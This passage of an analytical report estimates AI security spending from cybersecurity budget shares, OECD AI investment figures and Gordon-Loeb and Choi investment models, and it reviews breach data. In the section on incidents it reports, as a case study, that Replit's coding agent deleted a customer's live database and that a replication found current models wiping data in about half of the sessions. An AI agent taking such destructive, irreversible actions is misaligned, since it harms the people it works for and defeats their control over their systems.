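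Still, AI purchases alone could produce the whole decline in security's share. For example, a company might spend $100 million on IT, including $11.9 million on security. The next year it raises every part of its budget by 4%, which brings the total to $104 million and security to $12.4 million, and then buys $9.5 million of AI servers and software. Its IT spending is now $113.5 million, and security's share has fallen from 11.9% to 10.9%, even though the company hasn't cut any protection and spends about $500,000 more on security.

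Large companies seem to have followed this pattern. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 security chiefs at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Their security budgets grew by 5% in 2025 but fell as a share of IT spending. IANS says that AI and other IT infrastructure took a disproportionate part of the new IT money. Here too, the report gives no separate amount for AI.

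The median company in the IANS surveys did not raise its security budget in 2025 or 2026. When a security budget is flat, any growth in IT spending lowers its share. For example, a flat budget that is 10.9% of IT spending one year is 10.4% the next if IT spending grows by 5%. Average budget growth is higher than the median because a minority of companies raise their budgets quickly. Hinton reports average growth of 14% at companies with venture capital backing in 2026, compared with 1% at both government bodies and nonprofits.

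The same arithmetic applies to ENISA's staffing figures. Security employees and contractors fell to 10.6% of IT staff in 2024, the lowest proportion in its series, although the median security team grew slightly. Philippou and colleagues attribute most of the fall to faster growth in IT teams. The median share of spending didn't change over the same year, so security would appear to be losing ground only if measured by headcount.

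AI purchases lower cybersecurity's share of the IT budget only if they are counted as IT spending. A marketing department that pays for an AI writing tool from its own budget may leave the company's reported IT spending unchanged. Security budgets can also include AI spending. IANS gave AI its own line in the security budget for the first time in 2026, and Hinton reports that it accounts for 3% of the total. Hinton adds that such a line can include AI used for cybersecurity, so it isn't a measure of spending on AI security.

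A fall caused by the timing of purchases can reverse the next year. If the company that bought $9.5 million of AI servers and software buys none the following year, and everything else grows by another 4%, its cybersecurity share returns to 11.9%. A survey that counts purchases in full would show a drop and a recovery. One that counts depreciation, as Avasant's does, would spread the cost of the servers over several years and show a smaller, longer dip.

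## Turning general cybersecurity figures into an AI security estimate

An analyst who knows cybersecurity's share of IT spending needs only a figure for AI spending to estimate AI security spending. Here, *C* is cybersecurity spending, *T* is total IT spending, *A* is AI spending and *S* is AI security spending. Three simple calculations estimate *S*, and each depends on an assumption that its formula doesn't show.

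| Calculation | Formula | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | *S* ≤ *C* | The cybersecurity figure includes everything spent on AI security |
| Security share of AI spending | *S* = *A* × (*C* / *T*) | A dollar of AI gets as much protection as an average dollar of IT |
| AI share of security spending | *S* = *C* × (*A* / *T*) | AI takes up the same share of the security budget as of the IT budget |

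The firm in the earlier example spends $10 million a year on security and 20% of its IT budget on AI. If that IT budget is $100 million, AI accounts for $20 million of it. The ceiling is $10 million. The second calculation gives $20 million × 10% = $2 million, and the third gives $10 million × 20% = $2 million. The last two results agree because both calculations are *A* × *C* / *T* in a different order.

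However, the $2 million estimate doesn't match the firm's spending, which the proportional rule put at $2.8 million, including $1 million of AI-specific spending. A fuller formula is *S* = *r* × *A* × *C* / *T*, where *r* is security spending per dollar of AI spending divided by security spending per dollar of overall IT spending. For this firm *r* is 1.4, or 0.5 if the analyst counts only the AI-specific $1 million. The second and third calculations both assume that *r* is 1, and neither can be used to test that assumption.

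### Where the ceiling leaks

The ceiling looks like the safest of the three because AI security is part of cybersecurity by definition, but published totals don't include everything the definition covers. In the latest forecast reported by Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects worldwide security spending of $247.5 billion in 2026, not counting staff pay. If staff pay is 39% of security budgets worldwide, as in the IANS survey, the ceiling rises to about $406 billion. Companies that buy AI security through a product team may also leave it out of their reported security budgets.

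According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $248.9B security forecast makes securing AI the only segment accelerating* (2026), Gartner first counted spending on securing AI in its June 2026 forecast. Older totals, such as the $213 billion Gartner gave for 2025 in the summer of that year, may therefore also omit some AI security products.

This ceiling is so far above any direct estimate that it does little to narrow down the amount spent on AI security. Analysts can use it mainly to reject results from the other two calculations that exceed it.

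### Using the same IT total

The second and third calculations agree only if *T* is the same in both. Suppose the analyst takes AI's share of IT spending from a source that leaves out $40 million of the firm's IT salaries. AI spending is then $20 million out of $60 million, or 33%, and the third calculation gives $3.3 million instead of $2 million, which is too high by the ratio of the two totals, 100 to 60.

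The mismatch is larger with worldwide figures. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* puts worldwide AI spending at $2.67 trillion in 2026. Multiplying that by 9%, the typical cybersecurity share in Europe, gives $240 billion, which is 97% of Gartner's forecast for all security spending. Using 10.9% instead gives $291 billion, well above the forecast.

The AI spending forecast, like Gartner's IT total, is too broad to multiply by a security share taken from organisations' budgets. If security spending of $247.5 billion were 9% of IT spending, the world's IT spending would be $2.75 trillion, and nearly all of it would be on AI. Gartner's IT total is about $6.08 trillion. Security is 4.1% of that total and AI is 44%, so taking 4.1% of AI spending or 44% of security spending gives about $109 billion. This estimate is probably still somewhat high, because the IT total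 is from late 2025 and newer forecasts may be larger. It is also almost 40 times Gartner's figure of $2.8 billion for products that secure AI.

### How the OECD and European Commission estimate AI investment

Fonteneau and colleagues' estimate of AI investment, made for the OECD and the European Commission, is the closest thing to an official EU figure for *A*. Their method is also the closest official model for the proxy calculation, because both start with a well-measured total and attribute a percentage of it to AI. The OECD describes the method as experimental.

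The method has two steps. Fonteneau and colleagues first collect economy-wide totals for ten kinds of investment, mostly from Eurostat's national accounts. They then multiply each total by an AI intensity coefficient, which they derive from patents, scientific publications, university programmes or the workforce. The ten items fall into four categories, where ICT stands for information and communication technology:

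| Category | Items | Basis of the coefficient | AI investment in the EU, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of ICT specialists and university teachers, company training | AI's share of ICT specialists, university programmes and patents, respectively | €105.3 billion (41%) |
| Data and equipment | Hardware, software and databases, telecommunications equipment | AI patents divided by ICT patents | €95.4 billion (37%) |
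| Research and development | Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and publications | €33.4 billion (13%) |
| Other intellectual property | Organisational know-how, brands, design | AI's share of all patents | €22.9 billion (9%) |
| Total | | | €257 billion |

Germany, for example, invested about €30 billion in software and databases in 2023. In 2021, the latest year with usable patent data, it had 20.5 AI patents for every 100 ICT patents. Applying that ratio to the investment attributes €6.1 billion of it to AI.

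Using patents to estimate spending requires two assumptions. The first is that if a fifth of software patents involve AI, AI makes up about a fifth of the value of software on the market. The second is that buyers divide their spending in the same way as the market. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates would poorly capture AI services imported by firms in countries that develop little AI of their own.

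The method gives implausible results for some small countries. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated AI investment in hardware and software is zero. Lithuania had four AI patents for every three ICT patents, which is possible because the two groups are defined separately. Its coefficient is therefore 1.33, which puts AI investment in software at €1.7 billion, more than the €1.3 billion total for software.

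The coefficient for ICT specialists is even less direct. No country-level count of AI specialists was available, so Fonteneau and colleagues used the number of university places in programmes with AI content. This gives Germany a coefficient of 24%, which attributes €31.1 billion of its ICT pay to AI, or 12% of the EU estimate.

The economy-wide totals also include some estimates. For instance, Eurostat had no separate public-sector figure for German computer hardware, so Fonteneau and colleagues estimated one from the ratios of public to private investment in Austria and Sweden.

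An AI intensity coefficient for cybersecurity that doesn't use AI investment, such as one based on the share of security patents that mention AI, would probably measure the wrong thing. Many of those patents would describe using AI to detect attacks on ordinary networks rather than protecting AI systems.

### How robust the €257 billion is

In one of two checks on their result, Fonteneau and colleagues reduced its dependence on patents by averaging some coefficients with other indicators. For data and equipment, they averaged the patent ratio with AI's share of ICT specialists. The EU total fell by only 6%, to €241.6 billion, because much larger changes in individual countries partly offset each other. France's estimate dropped from €44.1 billion to €36.7 billion, while Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. The EU total is therefore a safer basis for an AI security estimate than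 the figure for any one country.

In the second check, Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. This produced the published range of €220 billion to €294 billion, about 14% either side of the central estimate. For data and equipment, the result moved by about 25%.

This test is milder than it sounds. Based on the published coefficients, the patent ratio for data and equipment has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.27, so adding or subtracting a full standard deviation would nearly double the mean or cut it almost to zero. Differences between countries also can't reveal an error that affects all of them, such as patents overstating AI's share of software purchases.

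The European Commission's earlier estimate of €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020 shows how much the coefficients matter. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) reached it in *AI Watch* using the same two steps and ten items. They compared AI patents with ICT patents worldwide, averaging over periods that began in 2000 or 2010, and the higher of the two ratios was 1.31%. They estimated the number of AI specialists from recent graduates, which gave an average share of 1.05% of ICT specialists. The corresponding averages in the 2025 paper are 28% and 16%. With a ratio of 1.31%, Germany's €30 billion of software investment would include about €0.4 billion for AI instead of €6.1 billion.

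AI's share of European software investment is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold in the short time between the two estimates, even though AI spread quickly and a long average lags behind a fast-growing technology. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* presents the €257 billion alongside the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030. The figure is almost thirteen times that target, whereas Evas and colleagues estimated 2020 investment at 64–80% of it.

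### A worked estimate for the EU

Multiplying AI investment of €257 billion by the 9% security share in ENISA's *NIS Investments* (2024) gives €23.1 billion as the cost of protecting AI in the EU in 2023. Applying the same share to only the €95.4 billion invested in data and equipment gives €8.6 billion.

Neither version matches the definition of IT spending behind ENISA's 9%, which covers staff as well as technology. The €257 billion is too broad because it includes brands, product design and laboratory research, much of which would never appear in an IT budget. The €95.4 billion leaves out staff, so it is too narrow.

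Adding the €101.3 billion that Fonteneau and colleagues attribute to ICT specialists' pay gives a better match, and raises the base to €196.6 billion and the estimate to €17.7 billion. This probably counts some pay twice, because national accounts often include programmers' pay in the value of in-house software. But investment figures leave out running costs that ENISA would count as IT spending, such as the monthly fee a law firm pays for an AI assistant.

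The 9% is also a median. Replacing it with the ratio of totals from the same survey, about 6.8%, lowers the estimate from €17.7 billion to €13.4 billion. This is the best-matched version of the calculation, though ENISA surveyed only critical sectors and manufacturing, while the investment figures cover the whole economy.

### Scope or shortfall

All these results are far above the only direct estimate in money. Gartner's figures imply that the world spent about $1.55 billion (€1.4 billion) on products for securing AI in 2025. The €23.1 billion estimate is more than 16 times as much, even though it covers only one region and a year two years earlier.

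It would be easy to conclude that Europe is spending a small fraction of what it should. Most of the gap, however, comes from what each figure includes. Removing the differences one at a time shows how much is left:

| Figure | € billion |
|---|---|
| 9% of all AI investment in the EU | 23.1 |
| Without research, training, teachers' pay, brands, design and organisational know-how | 17.7 |
| Without ICT specialists' pay | 8.6 |
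| Security software only, at 29% of security spending | 2.5 |
| The EU's part of Gartner's product market, if it is a quarter | 0.35 |

The 29% is software's share of security budgets in the 2025 IANS survey, and the quarter is an assumption for illustration. On these figures, about €20.6 billion of the €22.8 billion gap, or 90%, comes from a difference in scope. Gartner's product market excludes that spending, so its absence from Gartner's total isn't evidence that organisations are failing to spend it. They might still be spending too little on staff who protect AI, but Gartner's forecast can't show whether they are.

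The comparison could show a real shortfall, meaning that *r* is below 1 for security software, of at most the remaining €2.1 billion. Part of that amount reflects a difference in scope, because the €2.5 billion includes AI's portion of shared software such as login systems. Gartner advises businesses to combine existing security systems with specialised AI tools, and three-quarters of the large US companies in Pentera's survey already relied on existing tools. If 86% of the software that protects AI is shared, the shortfall disappears.

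The shortfall also disappears if the AI investment figure is too high. The higher estimate from Evas and colleagues would have grown to only about €34 billion by 2023, and data and equipment made up 29% of their total. Applying the earlier 9% and 29% shares to that part leaves about €0.3 billion for security software, roughly equal to the EU's assumed share of Gartner's market. Europe therefore seems to be spending either a seventh of the expected amount on AI security products or about the expected amount, depending on which set of official coefficients is used.

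### How the error carries through

The calculation multiplies by the security share, so any percentage error in the share causes the same percentage error in the estimate. The table shows the estimate in billions of euros for three shares: 5.8% from RH-ISAC's survey of retailers, 9% from ENISA and 10.9% from IANS.

| AI investment counted | 5.8% | 9% | 10.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and equipment (€95.4 billion) | 5.5 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
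| Data and equipment plus ICT specialists' pay (€196.6 billion) | 11.4 | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| Everything, low estimate (€220 billion) | 12.8 | 19.8 | 24.0 |
| Everything, central estimate (€257 billion) | 14.9 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| Everything, high estimate (€294 billion) | 17.1 | 26.5 | 32.0 |

Using a share of 5.8% instead of 9% lowers every estimate by 36%, and using 10.9% raises it by 21%. Errors in the share and the investment total compound. The highest share is 1.88 times the lowest and the highest investment total is 1.34 times the lowest, so the estimates for all AI investment range from €12.8 billion to €32.0 billion, a factor of 2.5.

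The 5.8% and 10.9% figures show how much the answer would change if an analyst picked a different well-known survey. They aren't the ends of a margin of error for Europe, since both come from surveys of mostly American security chiefs. The choice of survey matters less than the choice of what to count as AI investment, because the central total is 2.7 times the total for data and equipment alone. The choice of coefficients matters most. The estimates from Evas and colleagues, extended to 2023 at the growth rates they found for 2020, give AI investment of roughly €22 billion to €34 billion. At a 9% share, protecting it would cost €2 billion to €3 billion, well below every estimate in the table.

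Better security surveys would therefore do little to improve this estimate. Even if every organisation in the EU reported its exact cybersecurity share, the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of eight or more, because nobody knows how much of Europe's software and IT work is AI.

### How to report the result

This method estimates what AI security would cost if AI got average protection, so the result should be stated as a conditional, with a range. For the EU, a fair version would be: "If security spending were the same share of AI investment as of other IT investment, protecting AI would have cost roughly €4 billion to €32 billion in 2023. Under an older official method of identifying AI investment, the figure would be €2 billion to €3 billion." The €4 billion is 5.8% of investment in data and equipment, after the 25% reduction in the low scenario.

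The analyst should also state the formula, the year, the source of the security share, and whether that share is a median or a ratio of totals. The analyst should list what counts as AI investment and explain how the IT total used differs from the one behind the security share. Giving the result as €23.13 billion would suggest a precision that neither input has. Calling it the size of the AI security market would be wrong, because most of it isn't product sales. Adding it to Gartner's figure would count some spending twice.

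Publishing the estimate every year as a trend would be even riskier. Fonteneau and colleagues report that estimated AI investment in data and equipment fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents had fallen. With a constant security share, estimated AI security spending would have fallen too, even if no company in Europe had cut it. The OECD plans to update its AI investment figures for 2024 and 2025 once the underlying data are complete, which will make it tempting to publish a series.

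## Whether security spending should rise in step with AI spending

Applying cybersecurity's share of IT budgets to AI assumes that a dollar of AI needs as much protection as an average dollar of IT. Using the same share every year also assumes that the need per dollar doesn't change as AI becomes more capable. Economists who model security spending start instead from the expected loss, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost. Expected loss can grow at a very different rate from AI spending.

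### The Gordon and Loeb model

The best-known model is from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm is deciding how much to add to its existing protection for one set of information, such as a customer list. Three things matter:

- *v*, the chance of a breach if the firm adds nothing. This combines the chance that someone attacks with the chance that the attack succeeds.
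- *L*, the loss if a breach happens.
- *B*(*z*), the chance of a breach after the firm spends an extra *z*.

The firm's net benefit is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spends:

net benefit = [*v* − *B*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. A firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar.

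Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $5 million. Suppose also that spending *z* million dollars on security lowers the chance of a breach to 50% / (1 + 0.8*z*). This formula belongs to one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb study.

| Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
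| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| $0.5 million | 36% | $3.57 million | $4.07 million |
| $1.25 million | 25% | $2.50 million | $3.75 million |
| $2.5 million | 17% | $1.67 million | $4.17 million |
| $5 million | 10% | $1.00 million | $6.00 million |

The best choice is $1.25 million, or 25% of the original expected loss. Doubling it would prevent only another $830,000 of expected loss.

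Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their families of formulas, the best extra spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For this firm, the ceiling is $1.84 million.

The number *e* appears because in the second family, every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. The chance of a breach is then *v* × *e*^(−*hz*), where *h* measures how well the defences work, and the best spending is ln(*hvL*) / *h*. As a fraction of the expected loss *vL*, that spending is ln(*y*) / *y*, where *y* = *hvL*. This fraction peaks at 1/*e*, when *y* = *e*. A firm at that point would spend $1.84 million, cut the chance of a breach from 50% to 18.4%, and still have an expected loss of $1.84 million.

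A more vulnerable system doesn't always justify more spending. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples from the second family, with $400,000 at stake, the best extra spending is zero if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. There is little risk to remove in the first case, and removing it costs too much in the second. Similarly, if filters can't reliably stop prompt injection, a company may do better to limit what its AI agent can access than to buy more filters.

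### When the ceiling doesn't apply

The 37% limit applies to spending on top of existing protection, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) also makes clear. If the firm in the example already spends $3 million on login systems and firewalls, it could add $1.84 million without exceeding the limit. Comparing its whole security budget with 37% of its expected loss would be a mistake.

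Gordon and Loeb also assume that new protection has no fixed costs. If the firm had to pay $500,000 to install a tool before it provided any protection, the ceiling would rise to $2.34 million. They assume too that the firm cares only about its average loss, so they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets.

The ceiling also depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many more formulas linking spending to risk. The ceiling holds whenever each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before, or a smaller one.

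Some threats don't fit that pattern because enough money removes them completely. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson used such threats to build a counterexample that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, yet the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one smoothness condition on the curve brought the figure close to 100%. According to Willemson, Hausken had already exceeded the 37% limit, but by departing further from the original model, for instance with an S-shaped curve on which the first dollars achieve little.

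The best amount to spend can be higher still when attackers respond to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, or $10 million in the example. So 37% isn't a general law, but it is a useful reminder that protection can cost more than the losses it prevents.

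### Expected loss and AI budgets

Gordon and Loeb's formula includes neither the IT budget nor the amount spent on AI. Suppose two companies each spend $2 million a year on AI. One has a chatbot that summarises public documents, with an expected loss of $50,000. The other has an agent that can move customers' money, with an expected loss of $5 million. The 37% rule limits extra security spending to about $18,400 at the first company (0.9% of its AI spending) and $1.84 million at the second (92%).

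How much a firm should spend on security depends on how well the defences work as well as on the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives an example in which a firm should spend $4 million protecting a database with a 20% chance of a $100 million loss, but only $3 million on one with an 80% chance of the same loss. The example assumes that spending reduces risk faster for the more vulnerable database, so the third million removes most of the risk left after the first two.

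### A model of AI deployment

Gordon and Loeb take the risk as given. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models a firm that creates the risk by deploying AI. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in. Choi also assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to data and more authority to act before they have adequate controls, so a break-in does more damage.

Suppose a firm deploys *x* units of AI and buys *d* units of defence. The chance of a breach through the AI is *x* / (*x* + *d*), and the damage is *λθx*, where *λ* is the size of the loss and *θ* is the AI's capability. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss:

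expected loss = *λθx*² / (*x* + *d*)

One more unit of defence reduces this by *λθx*² / (*x* + *d*)². The firm should stop when that saving equals the cost of the unit, which is 1. Solving for *d* gives the best amount of defence per unit of AI:

*d* / *x* = √(*λθ*) − 1

If *λθ* is 1 or less, even the first unit of defence saves no more than it costs, so the firm buys no extra defence for its AI and relies on the security it already has.

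In this table, capability doubles from each row to the next while the size of the loss, *λ*, stays the same:

| Loss size × capability (*λθ*) | Best defence per unit of AI | Defence as a share of expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 10% | 8% |
| 2.42 | 56% | 23% |
| 4.84 | 120% | 25% |
| 9.68 | 211% | 22% |

The first doubling raises the best rate of defence more than fivefold, from 10% to 56%, partly because 1.21 is close to the point where defence starts to be worthwhile. The next doubling only slightly more than doubles the rate. The last column stays within Gordon and Loeb's ceiling because Choi's breach formula belongs to the same family as the one in the $5 million example, for which the maximum is 25%.

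More capable AI can also reduce AI deployment while increasing security spending. In Choi's model, a firm chooses how much AI to deploy and how much defence to buy, and when a breach would be very costly, better AI can lead it to deploy less. With Choi's settings for healthcare, doubling capability from 1 to 2 reduces the best deployment by 15%, from 1.17 units to 1.00, but roughly doubles the best defence, from 0.49 units to 1.00. An analyst who assumed that security spending was a constant share of AI deployment would predict a 15% fall in security spending.

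The best rate also varies between industries. Choi sets *λ* using IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, which were $3.48 million in retail and $9.77 million in healthcare. For AI of the same capability, the formula gives a rate of 19% in retail and 100% in healthcare. The healthcare rate is more than five times the retail rate, although a healthcare breach costs less than three times as much.

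### When a constant share would be right

In Choi's model, doubling the amount of AI at the same capability and loss size doubles the best amount of defence. Security spending should therefore stay a constant share of AI spending when a firm buys more of the same AI at the same price and gives it the same access. For example, if an insurer copies its claims assistant for a second country, with separate customer records and filters, its AI spending, expected loss and security spending could all double.

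Security's share of spending should fall if one filter can protect both assistants at little extra cost. Gordon and Loeb leave out this case, in which one investment protects several sets of information. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends their model and shows that better defensive technology could also reduce the amount worth spending.

The share should rise if the new AI is more capable and has more access. But if the firm gives a more capable assistant the same permissions as the old one, capability no longer adds to the damage in Choi's model, and the best share stays at 10%. In one of Choi's intermediate cases, damage grows with the square root of capability, and doubling capability raises the best share from 10% to 31%.

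AI spending also depends on prices. If the price of a model halves and the firm keeps using it in the same way, AI spending halves but the risk doesn't change. Security spending should then stay the same, so if it was 10% of AI spending, it should become 20%.

The amount of testing needed can grow much more slowly than the number of possible attacks, or slightly faster. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates how many rounds of testing are enough to find and fix every attack on a finite list. Suppose the list has 10,000 attacks, and each round has at least a 1% chance of finding any given attack that still works. Then 1,382 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of fixing them all. If new features raise the number of attacks to 100,000 and the 1% stays the same, 1,612 rounds are enough, an increase of 17%. If the longer list also makes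 each attack ten times harder to find, 16,119 rounds are enough, almost 12 times the original number.

Both results hold only if repairs work and later updates don't undo them. If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because a model can read ever longer conversations, testing may eventually find each attack but never reach a point where it has found them all.

### How far to trust these models

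Choi's formula is more useful for identifying what affects the best amount of defence than for calculating that amount. Choi measures deployment and defence on abstract scales, so the 10% doesn't mean ten cents per dollar of AI spending. Choi describes the industry figures as illustrations rather than estimates.

The link between capability and access is also an assumption. To support it, Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. But the survey doesn't show that more capable agents get more privileges, and Choi says no existing dataset records this.

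Choi's model also covers a single period, and its attackers don't respond to the firm's choices. It leaves out defensive AI, which might lower the best rate as models improve. It assumes that opportunities for attack grow exactly in proportion to deployment. When Choi lets them grow faster, defence no longer rises one for one with deployment, and the chance of a breach goes up as the firm deploys more AI.

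These limitations make the 56% unreliable as a forecast, but a constant share depends on even stronger assumptions. For the share to stay constant, expected loss, the effectiveness of defences and the price of AI would have to either stay fixed relative to one another or change in ways that happen to cancel out.

### Why firms may not spend the best amount

Even a correct formula for the best amount wouldn't show what firms actually spend, partly because other people bear some of the losses. If attackers steal customer records through a chatbot, the company might lose $10 million and its customers another $10 million. With a 50% chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending is $1.84 million if only the company's losses count and $3.68 million if its customers' losses count too. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*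 (2018) argues that such effects may make it rational for private firms to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society.

Choi's model gives a similar result. When outsiders lose as much as the firm does, counting their losses doubles *λ*. The best rate of defence then rises from 10% to 56%, and the best amount of AI to deploy falls.

Customers might reward careful companies, but they can't easily see how much a company spends on security. In the Bank of Canada model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, firms underinvest in security when clients can't observe their spending. A regulator could correct this by requiring minimum spending or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses. Either rule could raise AI security spending even if the amount of AI and the threat to it stayed the same.

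Firms also lack the information to work out the best amount to spend. *A Framework for Classifying and Comparing Models of Cyber Security Investment* (Rue, Pfleeger and Ortiz, 2007) attributes part of the difficulty to uncertainty about threats, vulnerabilities and how well protective measures work. In the $5 million example, a firm that put the chance of a breach at 10% instead of the correct 50% would spend nothing extra, although $1.25 million would be best. If it got the chance right but thought a breach would cost $40 million instead of $10 million, it would spend $3.75 million, three times the best amount. Such errors are probably more common with AI, because firms have few past incidents to learn from.

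### Spending and protection

Knowing exactly what a firm spends wouldn't show how well protected it is. Suppose a second firm faces the same 50% chance of losing $10 million, but its staff are more skilled, so spending $*z* million lowers its chance of a breach to 50% / (1 + 5*z*). The best amount for it to spend is $0.8 million, which reduces the chance to 10%. The first firm spends $1.25 million and still has a 25% chance of a breach.

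Good design can also reduce the need to spend. If a company limits what its AI agents can reach and so halves the damage from a breach, the best rate of defence in Choi's model falls from 56% to 10%. The chance of a breach rises from 64% to 91% because the company buys less monitoring and detection, but its expected loss falls by 29%. The company would appear less secure if judged by its spending or its number of breaches.

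Two kinds of AI security spending can also have different benefits. Majumdar and Chavan separate finding flaws before an attack from repairing them afterwards, and show that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. If a company pays to cut its average repair time from ten days to two, attackers may get in just as often but have only a fifth as long to copy data, a benefit that a count of incidents would miss.

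## Testing whether the general figure tracks AI security spending

Whatever firms ought to spend on protecting AI, general cybersecurity spending works as a proxy only if it follows what they do spend. The case for thinking that it does has four premises:

1. Ordinary security controls do most of the work of protecting AI, so the general figure already includes most of the cost.
2. AI security is a stable part of general cybersecurity spending.
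3. Organisations that spend more on cybersecurity also spend more on AI security.
4. The general figure doesn't rise or fall much for reasons unrelated to protecting AI.

### Do ordinary controls protect AI?

Records of real breaches mostly support this. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and the most common causes lay in the systems around the model. Compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27% of these AI breaches, and misconfigured cloud services also accounted for 27%. Together they account for between 27% and 54%, depending on how much they overlap. IBM's announcement doesn't list the other causes, so we can't tell from it how many breaches began with prompt injection or poisoned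 data.

A year earlier, IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) had found fewer AI breaches, again with mundane causes. The most common cause was a supply chain compromise, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. In the 2026 data, whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model made almost no difference, according to Joos (2026) in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*.

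The 92% in that headline doesn't show that missing access controls caused the breaches, because most organisations lacked these controls whether or not anyone had attacked their AI. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models.

Published software flaws support the same conclusion. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories that mention language models and found no new kind of coding weakness. The most common flaws let an attacker insert commands into a program or give it a malicious data file, and programmers knew about both long before language models. In a sample of 100 advisories, 44% involved supply-chain risks, 20% involved AI systems with too much authority, and 18% involved prompt injection. More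 than a third of the sample fell into several categories.

That overlap makes "ordinary" flaws hard to count. For example, one advisory describes how an attacker could run code through the software package spacy-llm by tampering with a prompt template. The advisory database classifies this as code injection, an ordinary flaw, but the attack uses text prepared for a model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts flaws by whether the model's own actions trigger them. Its collection has 41 flaws that the model's actions trigger and 75 others in software built around a model. The collection is meant for testing repair tools, so the 35% that the model's actions trigger isn't an estimate of how common such flaws are.

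Advisories are also skewed towards ordinary flaws because they describe code that someone can fix, whereas a model that obeys hidden instructions in an email may have no faulty code. Most problems never get an advisory. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security discussions on two platforms where developers share AI projects, and fewer than 0.1% had an official vulnerability number.

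Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, studied 199 incidents involving agents that were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. When Wang and colleagues recreated the situation, current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions. In 15 sessions where the software's tests used a temporary database, no data was lost.

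The 86% of these harmful incidents that involved no attacker are matters of AI safety, not failures of AI security. But Wang and colleagues advise an ordinary remedy, which is to keep the passwords for live systems out of an agent's reach. This would also limit what an attacker could do after hijacking the agent.

Prompt injection looks much more common when demonstrations are counted. Untrusted instructions were the root cause of 41% of the 199 incidents, which include attacks that researchers staged on commercial products. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) suggest that prompt injection is rarer outside demonstrations because attackers prefer methods that are cheaper and more reliable than attacking the model, such as phishing and stolen passwords. But the two studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, before any of the incidents that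 Wang and colleagues collected. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection, a forecast that combines an ordinary security failure with an AI-specific one.

The premise is probably true of the damage done so far. But it supports the proxy less than one might expect, because a company can own a control without applying it to its AI. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* surveyed 201 senior security decision-makers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 27% said their company's existing controls didn't explicitly cover AI systems, and another 58% said the controls covered them with known gaps. BCG found that only 23% of its respondents had applied monitoring or logging to their AI agents, though most large companies presumably monitor the rest of their network.

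Closing such a gap may cost almost nothing. If a firm already pays $500,000 a year for a login system, an administrator might need a week to add the firm's AI agents to it. The AI would then be far better protected, with no noticeable change in either the general figure or AI-specific spending.

### Is AI security a stable part of the total?

General information security spending does not track AI security spending in Gartner's forecasts. Gartner expects spending on products for securing AI to grow by 83% in 2026. Its forecasts of 2026 growth for information security as a whole range from 11.6%, given in the abstract by Upadhyay and colleagues, to 13.6%, given in Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*. The lower figure comes from an older edition and leaves out changes in exchange rates.

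| Worldwide spending | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI (billions of US dollars) | 1.55 | 2.84 | 4.78 |
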